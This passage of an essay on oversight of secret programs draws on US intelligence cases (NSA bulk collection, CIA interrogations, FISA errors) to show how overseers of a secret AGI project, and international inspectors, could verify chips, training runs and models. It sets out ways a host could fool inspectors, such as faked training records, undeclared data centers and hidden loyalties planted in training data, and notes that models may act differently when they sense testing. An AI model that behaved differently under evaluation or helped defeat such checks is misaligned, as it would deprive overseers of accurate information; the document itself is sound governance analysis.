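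The later record is mixed and includes failures. Ratcliffe's own reviewers blamed excessive compartmentation for some of the faults in the 2016 assessment. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the CIA had stopped writing joint assessments with the National Intelligence Council (carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*). A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully" in the council's process. The dispute grew out of a feud between the CIA and Gabbard's office, so it is less useful as evidence about secret planning than as evidence that sharing depends on good relations at the top.

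Compartmentation that excludes critics therefore counts as an unfixed problem, though the evidence for this is weaker than for politicization. The best recent example is a single assessment, and the reforms aimed more at sharing between agencies than at letting skeptics into secret plans. An AGI project would strain those reforms even more. Its leaders would have good reasons to keep model weights and training methods in small compartments, but the auditing experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite suggests that a critic may need this material.

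### Rules on paper and power over people

The reforms improved intelligence documents. In 1967 a reader of the final estimate would have struggled to tell how much the CIA's analysts disagreed with the military's count. The Venezuela memo of 2025 included the FBI's dissent, the other agencies' reasons for rejecting it and the limits of the evidence. Such a record helps later reviewers find technical errors because they can reconstruct who knew what. An AGI project should likewise require evaluators to record their uncertainty and disagreements before anyone in the leadership sees the result.

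The reforms gave much less protection to people. In the 2020 election case, the ombudsman told Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence, in person that he and other leaders had broken the law and their own directives. The ombudsman had a signed resignation letter in his pocket. To his credit, Ratcliffe let the report go to the Senate unchanged. But the outcome depended on a man the report criticized, and by then the election was two months past.

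Curlee proposes several ways to depend less on such choices. Congress could write the analytic standards into law and require a director who withdraws a report to explain why to the intelligence committees. It could let the ombudsman report directly to those committees and require notice before a removal. An employee who loses a clearance in retaliation can already appeal to a panel, but the agency head may ignore the panel's advice. Curlee would make the panel's findings binding.

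The proposal on withdrawn reports is the most promising because it would inform another branch without limiting whom the president can dismiss. Advance notice is a weak protection by itself, as the dismissed inspectors general found. Binding rulings on clearances would help individuals most, but they might conflict with the president's constitutional control over secrets.

Some damage would remain even if Congress passed everything on the list. Myre (2026), in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, reports that critics think Trump is dismantling much of what the agencies built after September 11. Experienced analysts who have left will not quickly return. A rival that watched Gabbard dismiss the people who wrote an unwelcome assessment would also have another reason to doubt what American evaluators said about an AGI system.

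The public knows what the council concluded about Venezuela because someone leaked the finding and the government later released the memo. Gabbard could remove the memo's authors, but people could still read what they had written. In a secret AGI project, an equally careful memo might be read only by the leadership and a few colleagues who had just watched its authors leave.

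## Overseers who know only what the agency tells them

In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, heard a White House briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance program. He then wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the program, much less endorse it, because he was not a technician or a lawyer and security rules stopped him from consulting anyone who was. The president had no power to dismiss Rockefeller, but that independence did little to help the senator evaluate the program.

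Legislators, judges and inspectors who oversee a secret program often learn about it mainly from the people who run it, and they can seldom ask an outside expert whether the account makes sense. If they find something wrong, they usually can't tell the public. In April 2026 Representative Thomas Massie announced that he had just read a top-secret court opinion raising "serious concerns" about FBI surveillance, as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. He could tell voters how he would vote but not what the judge had found. Either chamber of Congress can vote to publish a secret against the president's wishes, but neither has done so.

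### The reforms of the 1970s

Until 1975 a few senior legislators supervised the intelligence agencies informally and asked few questions. Then a Senate committee under Frank Church spent more than a year examining the agencies' files. It found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter apparently urging him to kill himself, and that the NSA and its predecessors had secretly obtained millions of Americans' telegrams over 30 years.

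The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and required agencies to get its permission for most wiretaps inside the United States aimed at spies and foreign powers. The chief justice picks the court's judges from the federal bench. A 1980 law required the agencies to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed".

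These were gains, because agencies that have to ask permission leave a record of what they asked for. But the new overseers still relied on the agencies for their facts. The surveillance court usually hears only the government's side, and in *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* it acknowledged that the agency asking for a warrant is the one with the relevant information. Since 2015 the judges have been able to appoint cleared outsiders to advise them, and they appointed two in 2025 to help review the Section 702 program. Swift (2026), in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*, reports that a former chief judge said the court frequently makes agencies modify their requests. It probably does, but the judges can only object to what an application reveals.

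### Phone records and internet traffic

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began letting the NSA collect Americans' phone records (who called whom and when) in bulk. Analysts could search the records only with numbers they had reason to link to terrorist groups. According to the court's *Order* (2009), the NSA reported in August 2006 that it compared new records each day with an "alert list" of 3,980 numbers. It assured the judges that the foreign numbers had all met the standard and that the domestic ones had court approval or a direct link to a number that qualified. It gave much the same description in every report until December 2008.

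The description was wrong from the start. By January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, and only 1,935 of them, about one in nine, had met the standard. The Justice Department notified the court that month, more than two and a half years after the collection began.

The NSA replied that some of its staff had thought the rule covered only "archived" records. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive a record. The agency's account of how the false description arose is easier to believe. One of its lawyers had circulated a draft in 2006 and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The NSA added that no single person had understood the whole system. For an AGI project, this is in some ways more worrying than a lie, because a liar knows the truth and might confess it.

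The NSA's first fixes did not stop the violations. After 31 analysts searched the records in 2008 without realizing it, the agency retrained its staff and changed its software so that users had to switch on access deliberately. Two analysts then searched with 280 unapproved numbers. In February 2009 the agency discovered a second automated tool that had been breaking the same rule since 2006. Walton concluded that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He wrote that he had relied on the government to monitor itself and no longer had confidence that it would.

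But he let the collection continue, because officials had sworn that it was vital to national security. He required analysts to get the court's approval for each search of the records, except to avert an imminent threat to life, and asked for proof of the program's value. The court restored normal searches that September. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported only in 2014 that it could not find one terrorist threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year.

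The government also misdescribed its surveillance under Section 702. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the collection of individual messages to, from or about foreign targets. The government disclosed in a letter of May 2, 2011, that the NSA was also collecting bundles of internet traffic, which could include the messages of people with no link to a target. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011 describes how Judge John Bates tried to find out how many purely domestic messages the NSA had collected.

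Agency staff examined 50,440 items by hand, from more than 13 million collected in six months. They found a domestic message in 10 of the 5,081 bundles in the sample, which implied between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year. They gave no estimate for items containing a single message, so the judge made his own:

- 10 ÷ 5,081 is about 0.197 percent.
- About 11.9 million of the items collected in six months held a single message, and 0.197 percent of these is about 23,000.
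- Over a full year that comes to as many as 46,000 domestic messages, in addition to the bundles.

This was good oversight. Bates saw what the agency had failed to count and worked out an upper limit for it, but every number he started from came from the NSA. He ruled that the agency's handling of the bundles broke both the surveillance law and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Within two months, the NSA had agreed to separate the riskiest material and to keep what it collected this way for two years instead of five.

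Bates also observed that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to substantially misrepresenting a major program. The two earlier cases were the phone records and the bulk collection of internet records, which the court had approved in July 2004 after the Justice Department's confrontation with the White House. The NSA exceeded that approval from the first day. Nearly every internet record contained some data that the judges had not authorized, and the agency did not detect this until 2009.

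An unnamed intelligence official played down the 2011 findings when they became public, according to Common Dreams (2013). There is no sign that the NSA wanted the domestic messages. But in 2016 the NSA admitted that its analysts had often broken the rules the court approved in 2011, and a judge blamed the late disclosure on an institutional lack of candor. In 2017 the agency stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target.

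### The CIA's interrogation program

The CIA's overseers faced something closer to deliberate concealment. From 2002 the agency held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad and interrogated them using methods such as waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. Justice Department lawyers had approved the methods based on the CIA's description of them.

The agency's inspector general, John Helgerson, was the first overseer to compare that description with the facts. He began in early 2003, after CIA officers raised concerns, and reported in May 2004. He found that interrogators had waterboarded prisoners far more often, and with much more water, than the lawyers had been led to expect. They had waterboarded one prisoner 183 times. The CIA's director suspended the harshest methods within weeks, though the agency later resumed some of them. In 2007 a new director, Michael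 Hayden, ordered an unusual inquiry into Helgerson's office.

Congress learned less about the CIA's interrogation program, and later. In September 2002, after the waterboarding had begun, the CIA briefed only the leaders of the two intelligence committees. The rest of the Senate committee first heard about the methods in September 2006, hours before President Bush described the program on television. The committee voted 14 to 1 in 2009 to investigate, following evidence that the CIA had misled it and had destroyed videotapes of interrogations over the objections of the White House counsel and the director of national intelligence (Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture*). The public had learned about the tapes from a newspaper rather than from the CIA.

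Senate staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA documents and published a 500-page summary in December 2014, about 12 years after the agency's interrogation program started. The CIA had said its methods produced intelligence it could not have obtained otherwise. The staff examined the 20 examples the CIA cited most often and rejected all of them. They also counted at least 119 prisoners, while the CIA had reported fewer than 100. They concluded that the agency had given inaccurate information to the White House, Congress, the Justice Department and even its own inspector general, according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014).

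John Brennan, then the CIA's director, admitted "shortcomings" but denied that the agency had misled anyone, and maintained that the interrogations had saved lives (Central Florida Public Media (2014)). Republicans on the committee recalled that he had privately called the study a "prosecutor's brief" (WCBU (2014)). In the Senate Intelligence Committee's minority views, they also objected that the study had cost more than $40 million and made no recommendations. Their better argument was that the staff had interviewed none of the CIA officers involved, partly because of a criminal investigation. The number of prisoners is a matter of record, though people can reasonably disagree about what the prisoners would have revealed under gentler questioning.

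The Senate staff did this work in a building the CIA had leased, on computers the CIA had set up. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the part of the network reserved for the Senate because they suspected the staff had obtained an internal CIA review without permission. That review partly supported the committee's findings. Brennan at first denied that the CIA had hacked into the Senate's computers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had gained improper access, and Brennan apologized. A board he appointed later cleared all five. A committee that tested an AGI model on the project's own servers would run the same risk, since the developers could watch every test and might prepare the model for the next one.

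### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI asked the surveillance court for permission to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, as a suspected Russian agent. The judges approved it and three renewals. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, according to ABA Journal's *Probe of Russian influence wasn’t motivated by bias, IG report says*.

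The FBI had not told the court, for instance, that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA and had told the agency about some of his meetings with Russians. An FBI lawyer doctored evidence to get the wiretap renewed in 2017 (The Washington Times (2019)), changing an email so that it denied Page was a CIA source. He later pleaded guilty. The FBI team also kept important facts from the Justice Department lawyers who were supposed to check its work, as a passage quoted in the National Review shows. The lawyers therefore could not correct the errors for the judges.

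Horowitz needed more than a million documents and about 20 months to establish this. He found no evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open its investigation of the Trump campaign. The FBI's director accepted the findings and ordered more than 40 changes. emptywheel's *The Inspector General Report on Carter Page Fails to Meet the Standard* (2019) agrees that the applications contained serious errors but argues that Horowitz's report has the same kind of errors, so even an overseer with excellent access can get facts wrong.

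The FBI already had a rule meant to prevent such mistakes. In 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 applications, and the next year the FBI began requiring agents to keep a file with proof of every factual claim. When Horowitz checked 29 unrelated applications, he found more than 400 breaches of that rule. Most were minor, but they show that the problem extended well beyond one politically charged case.

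### Searches that nobody counted

In April 2024 Congress tightened the rules for FBI searches of Section 702 data for Americans' messages, requiring agents to record a reason for each search and get approval. According to the Brennan Center, Justice Department officials discovered that August that the FBI had a "filtering" tool whose searches nobody counted or tracked. The FBI later deactivated the tool, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026).

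The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) gives a milder account, in which the tool was a drop-down menu for narrowing results that agents already had, and officials did not at first regard this as a separate search. The mistake is plausible and resembles the one over the alert list, when NSA staff decided that a rule about archived records did not apply to new ones. In both cases the people who were supposed to follow the rule also decided what it covered.

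On March 17, 2026, the court approved another year of surveillance but objected to similar tools at several agencies. The approval lets the program run until March 2027, although the law behind it lapsed in June (The American Prospect (2026); Masnick and Cushing). The government was still withholding the ruling in late November, and the public knows about it because the *New York Times* reported on it in April.

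The agencies reply that compliance is now very good. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports 98.9 percent compliance for searches about Americans. This is probably a real improvement, but the figure covers searches that the FBI identified and the Justice Department then reviewed, so anything the FBI does not regard as a search cannot lower it.

### How a complaint reaches Congress

Insiders could tell overseers what official briefings leave out. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee with an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still go to the committees, but must first get instructions from the agency head on how to do so securely. An employee with a complaint about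 the director of national intelligence therefore needs the director's cooperation.

In May 2025 a whistleblower accused intelligence leaders of restricting the circulation of a classified report for political reasons (IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Whistleblower Row Explodes As Claims Surface Report Was Locked Away*). The complaint reached the senior members of Congress entitled to see it on February 2, 2026. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes wrote in a letter (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) that Tulsi Gabbard, the director at the time, had partly blamed her acting general counsel for the delay. She had said the counsel never told her that she still owed the whistleblower instructions. The copy Warner and Himes received was heavily redacted. Gabbard's office refused to show them the underlying report, citing executive privilege, which normally protects a president's discussions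 with his advisers.

Newser's *After 8 Months, Complaint About Gabbard Still Sits in Safe* reports that Gabbard's office called the allegations baseless and politically motivated. It also reports that the acting inspector general found the claims against her not credible but could not reach a conclusion about a second agency. The claims may well be wrong, but Congress had no chance to judge them for eight months. The Freedom of the Press Foundation argues that Congress received the complaint only because of newspaper coverage.

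The same route had been faster in 2019, when an employee complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint on the Justice Department's advice, but the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told the committees about it, and they received it within about six weeks. Any later inspector general would know that Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April, and that in 2026 Gabbard's office accused him of helping to "manufacture a conspiracy" (ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026)).

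Employees who use the approved route also take a risk. In 2002 three former NSA officials and a House committee staff member complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about waste in a surveillance project. In 2007 FBI agents searched their homes for evidence of a leak to the press, but prosecutors never charged them. Congress outlawed reprisals against intelligence whistleblowers in 2014. In 2018 reporters obtained an unpublished official review of 190 complaints of reprisal at six agencies. The agencies had sided with the employee in one case, after 742 days.

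### Who found the problems

The table shows how long each discovery took. For the interrogation program, the dates are those of the two main reports.

| Program | Problem began | Overseers learned | Who found it | Details became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet records | 2004 | 2009 | NSA | 2013 |
| Phone records | 2006 | 2009 | Justice Department, NSA | 2013 |
| Section 702 bundles | By 2008 | 2011 | The government, which wrote to the court | 2013 |
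| CIA interrogations | 2002 | 2004 and 2014 | CIA inspector general, Senate staff | 2014 |
| Carter Page wiretaps | 2016 | 2019 | Justice Department inspector general | 2019 |
| FBI filtering tool | By 2024 | 2024 | Justice Department | 2025 |

This failure returned after reforms aimed at it, so by that measure it is unfixed. The NSA misdescribed its collection to a court that Congress had created to supervise it, and did so again after Walton's order. The FBI made its errors in the Page case 15 years after adopting its rule on documenting facts.

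The overseers still achieved a good deal. Nothing in the table is as bad as the FBI's letter to King. The Justice Department found the filtering tool within months, whereas the telegram program had lasted 30 years. Judges forced the NSA to change how it searched and stored its data. In 2015, the year after the Senate study, Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in the Army's published manual.

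But the surveillance court did not discover any of these problems itself. Except for what the Senate found about the CIA, officials in the executive branch uncovered them and told the judges. The leadership can't dismiss those judges, but it can dismiss the inspectors general and government lawyers they relied on. If a president replaced those officials with loyal ones, the judges would keep their powers but might never learn of a problem that called for using them. The executive checks and the court are therefore much less independent of each other, in the sense used in the earlier formula, than they look.

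Legislators can investigate for themselves, but they are slow and don't always want to. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) spent four years investigating the agencies' handling of "anomalous health incidents", the unexplained illnesses that American officials first reported in Cuba, before publishing its findings in December 2026. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) urges the new Congress to demand answers about the treatment of the intelligence agencies. A committee led by the president's opponents will probably ask harder questions, but oversight of a secret program then depends partly on elections decided by other issues.

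Outsiders have had little reason to trust this oversight. The court's 2009 and 2011 rulings stayed secret until 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks put pressure on the government to release them. The disclosures did not reassure even American allies. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because it found American supervision of surveillance inadequate.

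### Checking a model

An AGI project's overseers would probably get even less accurate information than the NSA's did. The NSA's phone system was only a database, but the agency's staff were still working out how their own tools used the records more than six weeks after its director ordered a full review in January 2009. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights and list what it will do, so an AGI project's staff could misdescribe their model in good faith for much longer.

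To check what the agency told them, overseers would have to test the model themselves. Bates could estimate the number of domestic messages with a little arithmetic, but a judge cannot calculate whether a model is hiding an ability. Testing for that would take access to the model, a large number of specialized chips and engineers who know how to look. The project would control access to the model and might have already bought many of the chips and hired many of the engineers. Congress closed its scientific advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Its committees can still hire experts, as the House did when three physicists reviewed the safety of nuclear warheads in 1990, but few people outside the leading developers have worked on the largest models.

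AI could also make oversight easier. The Senate staff took years to read the CIA's documents, and an AI system could search the same pages in days. Overseers could also copy a model and test it repeatedly, but they can't review an interrogation once the tapes are gone. These advantages would be large if the overseers had their own computers and an AI system that the project had not built. If the project's system were far ahead of every other, the overseers might have to choose between a weak system and one supplied by the people they were checking.

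Even if Congress paid for the chips, hired the engineers and required the project to hand over complete logs, it would still have to confirm that the model it received for testing was the one the project was using.

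## How outside inspectors would verify an AGI project

Foreign inspectors would have the same difficulty, with less access than a congressional committee and more reason to suspect a trick. Most researchers who have studied the problem therefore propose starting with the chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. That makes them easier to track than research ideas or copies of the model, which fit on a few disks. If inspectors know where the chips are and what each one was used for, they can work out which models were trained on them.

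In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers could spread training across many small data centers, that better algorithms would quickly make each chip more useful, and that states would use AI for purposes they wanted to keep secret. Even so, they concluded that rules about what data centers compute, which nobody can verify today, could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then. A rival that fears for its missiles would therefore struggle to check the capability that worries it most, because states are least willing to open that kind of capability to inspection.

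### A rule that inspectors can measure

Inspectors need rules about things they can measure, because they cannot directly check whether a project is safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, mostly at RAND, 2025) considers rules about the models, data and code in computing jobs that occupy thousands of AI chips for months. A rule might cap the computation in any one training run, or require developers, before they use a model widely, to test whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. The paper leaves open which rules would prevent harm. Inspectors could correctly report that a project obeyed every rule in a treaty even if the project was dangerous.

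The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence could well cause human extinction, has drafted a very restrictive treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out its main terms:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model.
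- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Research that brings superintelligence closer, or that would make the treaty harder to verify, becomes illegal.

The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the treaty, and each could also check the other by its own means.

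An H100 can sustain about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so 16 of them can perform about 8 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, a training run would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper limit in about four years. Someone with a small, legal and unmonitored cluster could therefore train models that are supposed to need approval, but could hardly train one large enough to be banned without more chips.

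An AGI project would be illegal under this treaty, so inspectors would search for one instead of supervising it. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. A milder agreement could let projects continue, subject to tests and limits. Inspectors would use much the same methods either way, because they would still have to find out which models, data and code the chips were using.

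### What the host declares

Verification would begin with a confidential declaration by the host, meaning the state that runs the project or governs the companies involved. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, the owners and users of large groups of AI chips declare what they own and what jobs they ran. For a training run, that includes the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

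- The chips ran the declared jobs as described.
- Those jobs followed the rule.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- The host has no other large stock of AI chips.

If all four claims are true, no large violation has occurred. A host that wanted to cheat would look for the claim that inspectors check least well. Near-perfect monitoring of known data centers is therefore worth little if the host can easily hide another one.

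No government would hand its best model to a rival's inspectors, so the inspectors need a way to check the declaration without obtaining the model's secrets. One option is a data center that both sides guard. The inspectors provide and operate the chips, which lets them trust the results. The host controls the doors and cables, and lets nothing out except a short answer such as "complies" or "does not comply". In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that such a center would take one to six years to design and build. Harack and colleagues also make a jointly guarded data center a central part of their scheme, along with simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centers.

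Such a center could help confirm a model's identity. The host would supply the weights for testing, and secure hardware would compute a digital fingerprint of them. Similar hardware at the project's own data centers would compute the fingerprint of the model in daily use. If the fingerprints matched, the inspectors would know they had tested the right model. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to four years, but they doubted that existing chips could resist a determined government.

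Negotiators would also have to choose who does the checking. Baker and colleagues note that a host may more readily trust the good faith of an international body than that of a national office, but that an international body takes longer to set up and lacks a major power's intelligence agencies. They suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of neutral countries to conduct interviews.

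### Counting and locating chips

The simplest way to count chips is to visit the data center. Inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the host's register, look for signs of tampering, and leave cameras and seals behind. Scher and Thiergart judged that inspections could start immediately and that a register could be ready in less than a year. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their work repeats that in-person inspection could begin almost at once if governments agreed.

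New chips are fairly easy to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory, then make random checks on the recorded chips until their owners destroy them. Chips already in use are harder to track, because Scher and Thiergart counted millions of them in 2024 and knew of no central record of where they were.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that whatever answered is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. To prove that the right chip answered, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. If the host extracts that key, a device in the declared building can answer for a chip that is somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a system like this would take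 two to four years, mainly because of the work needed to protect the keys.

### Checking what the chips run

A chip in the right building may still be doing the wrong work. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and grouped the most promising methods into six layers:

- Security features inside the chips would keep signed records of what each chip ran. They could give the most exact picture, but individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in other products. If the chips proved insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
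- Network taps would copy some of the data that passes between chips, and inspectors would compare it with the declared job. Each tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so inspectors could keep only a sample. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such data that the chips ran only the declared code.
- Sensors outside the chips would measure physical signs of activity, such as electricity use. Inspectors would compare the readings with the declared work and re-run parts of that work.
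- Whistleblower programs would give the project's staff a safe way to report violations.
- Interviews might expose contradictions between what different employees say.
- National intelligence agencies would look for violations with spies, intercepted messages and computer intrusions.

In principle, a complete version of any one layer could check all four claims. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programs "implementation-ready" but leave open how well these programs would work against a determined state. They expect a host could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

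The six layers are less vulnerable to common-cause failure than a series of executive checks, because one can still work when another fails. An engineer can report a violation that a flawed chip missed, and electricity meters still record power use if engineers stay silent out of loyalty. But five of the six layers work properly only while the host cooperates, so a leader who expels the inspectors can disable all five at once, leaving only national intelligence.

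Small errors matter when inspectors use electricity sensors to check declared jobs. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can match declared jobs to only 90 percent of that time, the missing 10 percent equals 1,000 chips running for the whole month. At the speed used above, those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the limit in MIRI's proposed ban. Even 90 percent may be hard to reach, because an AI chip can spend anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its capacity on useful work, and its electricity use does not directly reveal how much.

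Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that may work better for data centers that are only supposed to run finished models. Inspectors would check that the chips sit in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text but not the huge volumes of data that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method would take one to two years to develop. It will become less useful as developers get better at training over slow connections, and it would not suit a project that is allowed to train models.

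### Re-running jobs at random

Inspectors can test a declaration by repeating part of the work. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The host gives the joint data center its code, data and checkpoints, and must commit to these records before it learns which parts the inspectors will choose. The inspectors then pick pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random. They repeat the training steps from the earlier checkpoint in each pair and check whether the result is close to the later one.

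Suppose the host declares 10,000 jobs and 2 percent of them break the rule. If inspectors pick one at random, the chance that it is clean is 0.98. The chance that 100 picks are all clean is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Inspectors who repeated about 1 percent of the jobs would catch the host about 87 percent of the time. That rate depends heavily on how common the violations are.

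| Share of declared jobs that break the rule | Chance of a find with 100 checks | Chance of a find with 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.02% | 2% | 6% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every violation they pick. If they recognized only half, 100 checks would find a 2 percent violation about 63 percent of the time.

Inspectors should sample at random from hours of chip time instead of from the list of jobs. An AGI project might need only one illegal training run, and the bottom row shows how hard a single violation is to find by sampling jobs. But a large run uses a great deal of chip time. If inspectors sampled by chip time, a single job that used 2 percent of the total would be as easy to find as 200 violations among 10,000 jobs would be if they sampled by job. A small violation would be hard to find either way.

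A dishonest host would try to fake records that pass the test. It might join pieces of different training runs together, or write code that copies in a finished model while appearing to train one. Baker and colleagues list defenses, such as requiring the host to start from random weights and to feed in its data in a random order. Random ordering fails when a model generates its own training data as it learns, because the data doesn't exist in advance to be shuffled. They caution that researchers have tested the defenses only a little and that someone may invent a new attack. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the whole approach is one to five years from use.

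### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors choose which jobs to repeat from the host's own list. A job that ran on hidden chips is not on that list, so they have zero chance of picking it, even if they re-run all 10,000 listed jobs. The 87 percent figure covers only the honesty of what the host declared, not what it left out.

Large hidden sites leave traces. Scher and Thiergart calculated that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, and satellites can photograph construction and detect heat. But the world already had around 500 data centers that used more than 10 megawatts, and a satellite image does not show which kind of chip is inside. A host could also generate the power itself, since some aircraft carriers have reactors that are large enough. Scher and Thiergart therefore thought it safer to track chips from the factory than to search for secret buildings.

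*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reaches a similar view after cataloging 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. One violator it considers is a secret state project modeled on the Manhattan Project, with skilled security staff and its own data centers. It concludes that data centers unknown to inspectors are the hardest problem, and that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find a hidden project.

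Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a violation when many people know about it. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, Meta 529 on Llama 3, and Google 1,254 on Gemini. Builders, electricians and chip suppliers would also know something. Suppose that 300 people know about a violation and that each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If automation cuts the number of people who know to 20, that chance falls to 18 percent. The real chances could be lower, because careful leaders would choose people for their loyalty and watch them closely.

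Baker and colleagues describe a scheme that might protect whistleblowers. The host would regularly send staff to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last equally long, so its length wouldn't reveal who had reported something. Each employee would use a guarded computer, with its screen hidden from both sides' representatives, to read the host's declarations about their own work and report anything false. Employees could also report if the host had sent impostors or left out important people.

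This would give staff a regular route to people outside their leadership's control, which American intelligence employees lack. Rewards could help. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and Scher notes that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, who would otherwise remain within the host's reach. Even then, compartmentation might leave most employees with nothing to report, because each would see only a true description of their own small task.

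Interviews can reveal information even when the people interviewed don't intend to share it. Inspectors could ask several engineers separately what they worked on and compare their answers with the declared jobs, since a false story is harder to keep consistent when many people have to tell it. Both sides would agree in advance on which subjects inspectors could ask about, so that the interviews couldn't be used to steal trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart thought interviews and whistleblower programs could both be ready in less than a year.

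A tip or an inconsistent answer may lead inspectors to a building that the host never declared. They then need the right to enter before anyone can move the equipment. Scher would like international search warrants, perhaps issued by a judge the host has accepted, and short-notice challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under that convention. If the evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate further, demand a temporary halt at the data center, or recommend partial penalties.

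National intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without anyone's permission. A spy, an intercepted message or an unexplained purchase of chips may show where inspectors should go. But Harack and colleagues warn that such methods reveal little about what a state's computers are doing. They can more easily show that a suspicious data center exists than prove that it broke a limit on training. Agencies may also refuse to explain how they know, which makes their claims harder for other countries to trust.

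### Goals, loyalties and ideas

Inspectors can count chips, visit sites and, with better tools, measure computation, but they would find it much harder to learn a model's goals. They could use the joint data center to confirm that they had the right model and ran the agreed tests on it, though the tests might be poor. Scher and Thiergart estimated that better tests would take one to five years to develop. According to MIRI's summary, in 2026 AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators could test them. Models may also behave differently when cues suggest they are being tested, which makes behavioral tests harder for both insiders and outsiders to interpret.

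A hidden loyalty to one leader would be harder still to find. Re-running could help by confirming which data and code produced the model, since training data helped the auditors in the experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite. But a host could disguise the harmful examples among trillions of harmless words, and Baker and colleagues describe no reliable way to catch this. Consulting a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a leader's small-scale use of the model to plan a purge could fall below the level that most of these methods cover.

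States could agree to train every advanced model to refuse to break international agreements. Scher and Thiergart thought this might be feasible for the models of 2024 after a few years of research. For more capable systems they estimated "1–100? years", because the timeline depends on whether anyone can reliably give such a system the intended values.

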